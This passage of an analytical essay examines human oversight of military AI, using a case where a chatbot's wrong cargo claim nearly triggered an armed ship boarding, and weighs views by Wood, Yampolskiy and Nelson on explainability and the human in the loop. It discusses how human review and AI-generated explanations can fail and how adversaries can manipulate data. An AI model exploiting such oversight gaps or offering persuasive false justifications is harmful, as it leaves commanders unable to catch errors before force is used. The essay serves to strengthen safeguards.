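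The need for legal review is a good reason not to let every operator correct a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) cites legal scholars who argue that weapons that keep learning during use need a much stricter legal review. A correction made in the field raises a similar problem, because the weapon in use then differs slightly from the one the lawyers approved. Operators could report errors and propose changes, while someone else tests and approves the new version.

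The chatbot's answer in the ship case nearly led to an armed boarding, but rules on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the chatbot because it was not a weapon. CNN's sources said different parts of the government used different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying their output. Another source, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties.

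US policy has moved towards faster adoption. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to remove "bureaucratic barriers" and make leading AI models available to three million military and civilian staff. The senators criticise both this strategy and the administration's decision to revoke National Security Memorandum 25, an earlier presidential directive on AI. They want standards that keep AI-generated errors out of any intelligence report the government circulates. Keeping out every error would be hard, but a requirement to check sources before circulation could have stopped the ship report much earlier.

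### Whether operators need explanations

The Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross treat explainability as relevant to responsible military AI. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they risk overrating it. He accepts that explanations help engineers design a system and find out why it failed, but doubts that they are much help to the people who use it in combat.

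Some weapons contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radio signals associated with radars and jammers, and some missile defences select targets mainly by speed and heading. The crew needs to know when such a weapon will work and when it won't, and training can teach them this without making them engineers.

More complex systems are harder to predict, partly because nobody knows what they will encounter. Wood discusses a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators can't list its movements in advance, just as they couldn't list a soldier's. In his view, they need to predict only what it will do in a given situation. An explanation during an unsupervised mission is useless because nobody is there to read it. Before the mission, a list of everything that might influence the drone's decisions would be too long to help, and a shorter list could omit the factor that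 matters.

Wood warns that even when a person supervises the system, a short explanation can mislead them. He cites two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a flute, but the maps looked almost the same. He adds that a fuller explanation might reveal the fault but take too long to read in combat or require a computer scientist to interpret.

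Wood also worries that commanders may assume anyone can operate a system that explains itself, or that an operator trained on one system can switch to a similar one. He would rather have people train with a particular machine until they know how it behaves, much as a handler knows a dog.

His argument is convincing for split-second decisions. An operator who knows from experience that a detector fails on snow can refuse to use it there without understanding why it fails.

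But an operator's experience with a system is useful only while the system stays the same. Wood does not consider systems that learn during use, and Army Cyber Command retrains its agents when needed. After an update, some of what a team knows about an agent's habits may be out of date, and the team may not know which part. A plain account of what the developer changed, and which test results changed with it, would help the team more than relearning the agent's habits through use.

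The distinction between users and troubleshooters is also less clear outside combat. The officials who stopped the boarding were users of the intelligence report, and they found the fault by going back to the source data. They needed to know which evidence supported the claim, but they didn't need a heat map or an account of the chatbot's weights. The operation's planners had time to prepare a boarding party and launch aircraft, so they also had time to read a manifest. Similarly, the after-action review helped game players with no AI training find an agent's faults.

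Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, largely disagrees with Wood. He argues in The Western Journal that operators who can't understand an AI system or reliably override it are not really in control. Both want operators who know when to intervene, but they differ on whether an operator can learn this from practice alone. That seems possible for a missile defence system with a few well-known failures, but much less so for a chatbot that can be asked about any cargo on any ship.

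### The human in the loop as a safeguard

Nelson calls the human in the loop a "sticking plaster". He considers it necessary and expects it to work well for slow, low-risk tasks, but doubts that people can keep up with software that assesses a situation, decides and acts by itself. People also can't catch errors they can't see, such as those caused by an enemy manipulating the data. He adds that the explanations users receive are often generated by AI too and may hide the real reason for an output. An analyst who asks a chatbot to justify its mistaken claim about a cargo may get a persuasive argument for it.

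The ship case supports much of this criticism. The analyst was in the loop from the beginning, asking the question, reading the answer and sending out the report. More people then read the report and planned an operation. Adding reviewers helps only if they can see different evidence. If three reviewers each independently catch half of all errors, only one error in eight gets past them. If all three see the same finished report without its sources, an error that the first can't detect will probably get past the other two.

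Nevertheless, people stopped the operation, and no press account mentions an automatic check that would have done so. Nelson recommends testing systems under realistic stress and designing them to refer decisions to people only when it really matters, but deciding when it matters is difficult. Low confidence is a poor trigger, because a chatbot that identifies cargo as nuclear components with high confidence won't refer it to anyone. A safer rule would depend on the consequences of a mistake. Under such a rule, a second person would have to compare a report's main claim with the original source before the report could set off an armed operation, however confident the software or the first analyst was.
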